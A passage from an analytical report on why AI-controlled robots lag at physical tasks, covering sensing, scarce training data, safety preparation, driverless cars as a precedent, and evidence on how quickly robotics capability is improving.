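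The lack of an undo command in physical work probably increases the harm from mistakes more than their number. A robot can pick up a dropped toy, and in one of Figure's demonstrations a robot missed a toy and tried again from another angle. But a robot can't restore a pipe it has drilled through, while an agent that deletes a file can often recover it from a backup.

The evidence for poor sensing as a cause is stronger, though the difficulty seems to lie more in interpreting what the robot senses than in the cameras. Human operators completed every real RoboDojo task with the same arms, so the arms were good enough. However, the operators had over 1,500 hours of practice and may have seen the scene better than a policy could. Berman and colleagues gave language models extra visual information about the simulated kitchen. Depth maps made little difference, but Claude Mythos Preview's success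 rate rose from 6% to 32% with a cursor that reported what it was pointing at and the distance to it.

The models made similar spatial mistakes when controlling a real robot dog. Opus 4.6 misjudged a small bin in the dog's path as safely to one side, and the dog walked into it, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door until somebody stopped it. No model could complete a loop of the office corridors.

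It is less clear how much a better sense of touch would help. Figure has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, but it changed the software at the same time, so its results don't isolate the effect of either.

Scarce training data has the most direct experimental support. Language models could learn from text and code that people had already written, but few people had recorded how it feels to fold a towel. RoboDojo provides about 18 hours of demonstrations on real robots, which operators had to perform and people then checked. To get far more data, Figure records people doing ordinary activities. Its *Project Go-Big* announcement describes a partnership with a property company that owns over 100,000 homes. By September, according to 腾讯科技, Figure's collection was growing by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day.

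Figure compared two versions of its model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores. The version that had first learned from the human recordings succeeded in 56% of attempts, and the other, which started from random settings, succeeded in 9%. Figure's previous model had started from an existing model trained on images and text, so the comparison shows that broad experience helps a great deal, but not how much better human recordings are than other kinds of pretraining.

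RoboDojo's results also suggest that policies need more varied training data. When Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter, the best policy's score on one group of tasks fell from 22.0% to 1.6%. The training data included demonstrations of those tasks only in the standard setting, plus a small set of unrelated movements in varied scenes.

Safety work takes time before a robot can do anything useful. In *Getting out of the way*, Bercik (2026) describes a hobby project that used OpenAI's Codex to program a $415 robot arm. Much of the early work went into software that would cut the power if a motor was overloaded. A programmer running faulty code in a sandbox doesn't need this preparation. Danger explains why people test and deploy robots cautiously, but it doesn't explain why control policies fail in a simulator.

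Weak automatic checks are a bigger problem for some jobs than others. An instrument can measure a chemical reaction, but a person has to judge whether a bed looks properly made. Better checks would help developers train robots and help owners notice when a robot has failed. They would not help a robot plug in a charger, because it is already obvious whether that has worked.

### Driverless cars as a hard case

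The risk of dangerous, irreversible mistakes can delay autonomy in physical tasks for years without preventing it, as driverless cars show. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

Driving avoids some of the other difficulties. A car only needs to steer, accelerate and brake, and it should touch nothing except the road. Developers can collect data from human-driven cars, and the same vehicle performs the same task every day. A household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on and may be given tasks it has never done before.

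Waymo's driverless cars still need people. Remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation, and others clean, charge and repair the vehicles. Both sides of the debate about robots can use Waymo's history, because it shows that a physical task can become autonomous, but also that a company may take more than a decade to get from early prototypes to a public service.

### How quickly the gap is closing

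General-purpose models are part of the case for rapid change. Ilie and colleagues say the gains in Project Fetch came without any concerted effort to improve robotics. Within weeks, Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's simulated score. Sunday reports that as its underlying model improves, small amounts of practice in its own facilities carry over better to unfamiliar homes. Clark argues that if robots can now generalise this way, progress and adoption could speed up soon. A software improvement can also reach every compatible robot at once.

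The opposing case rests on how robots perform outside simulations and familiar jobs. In the best published result from unfamiliar homes, the robot failed 44% of its attempts at chores it had been trained to do. Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics. Factories have deployed robots at one station at a time, and somebody has to build, transport and repair each new machine. China's programme aims to be able to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 by the end of the year, while factories worldwide already use five million industrial robots, most of which follow fixed routines.

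The evidence for rapid progress is strongest for the parts of physical projects that agents can do on a computer, such as designing a circuit or connecting to a robot. Progress in handling objects also looks fast, but much of the evidence comes from simulations and companies' own trials. A direct test would have Fable 5.2 control the arms in RoboDojo's 18 real tasks, in real time and with independent scoring. A score near 65% would be strong evidence that the gap is closing quickly, since the best policy in July scored 12.8%.
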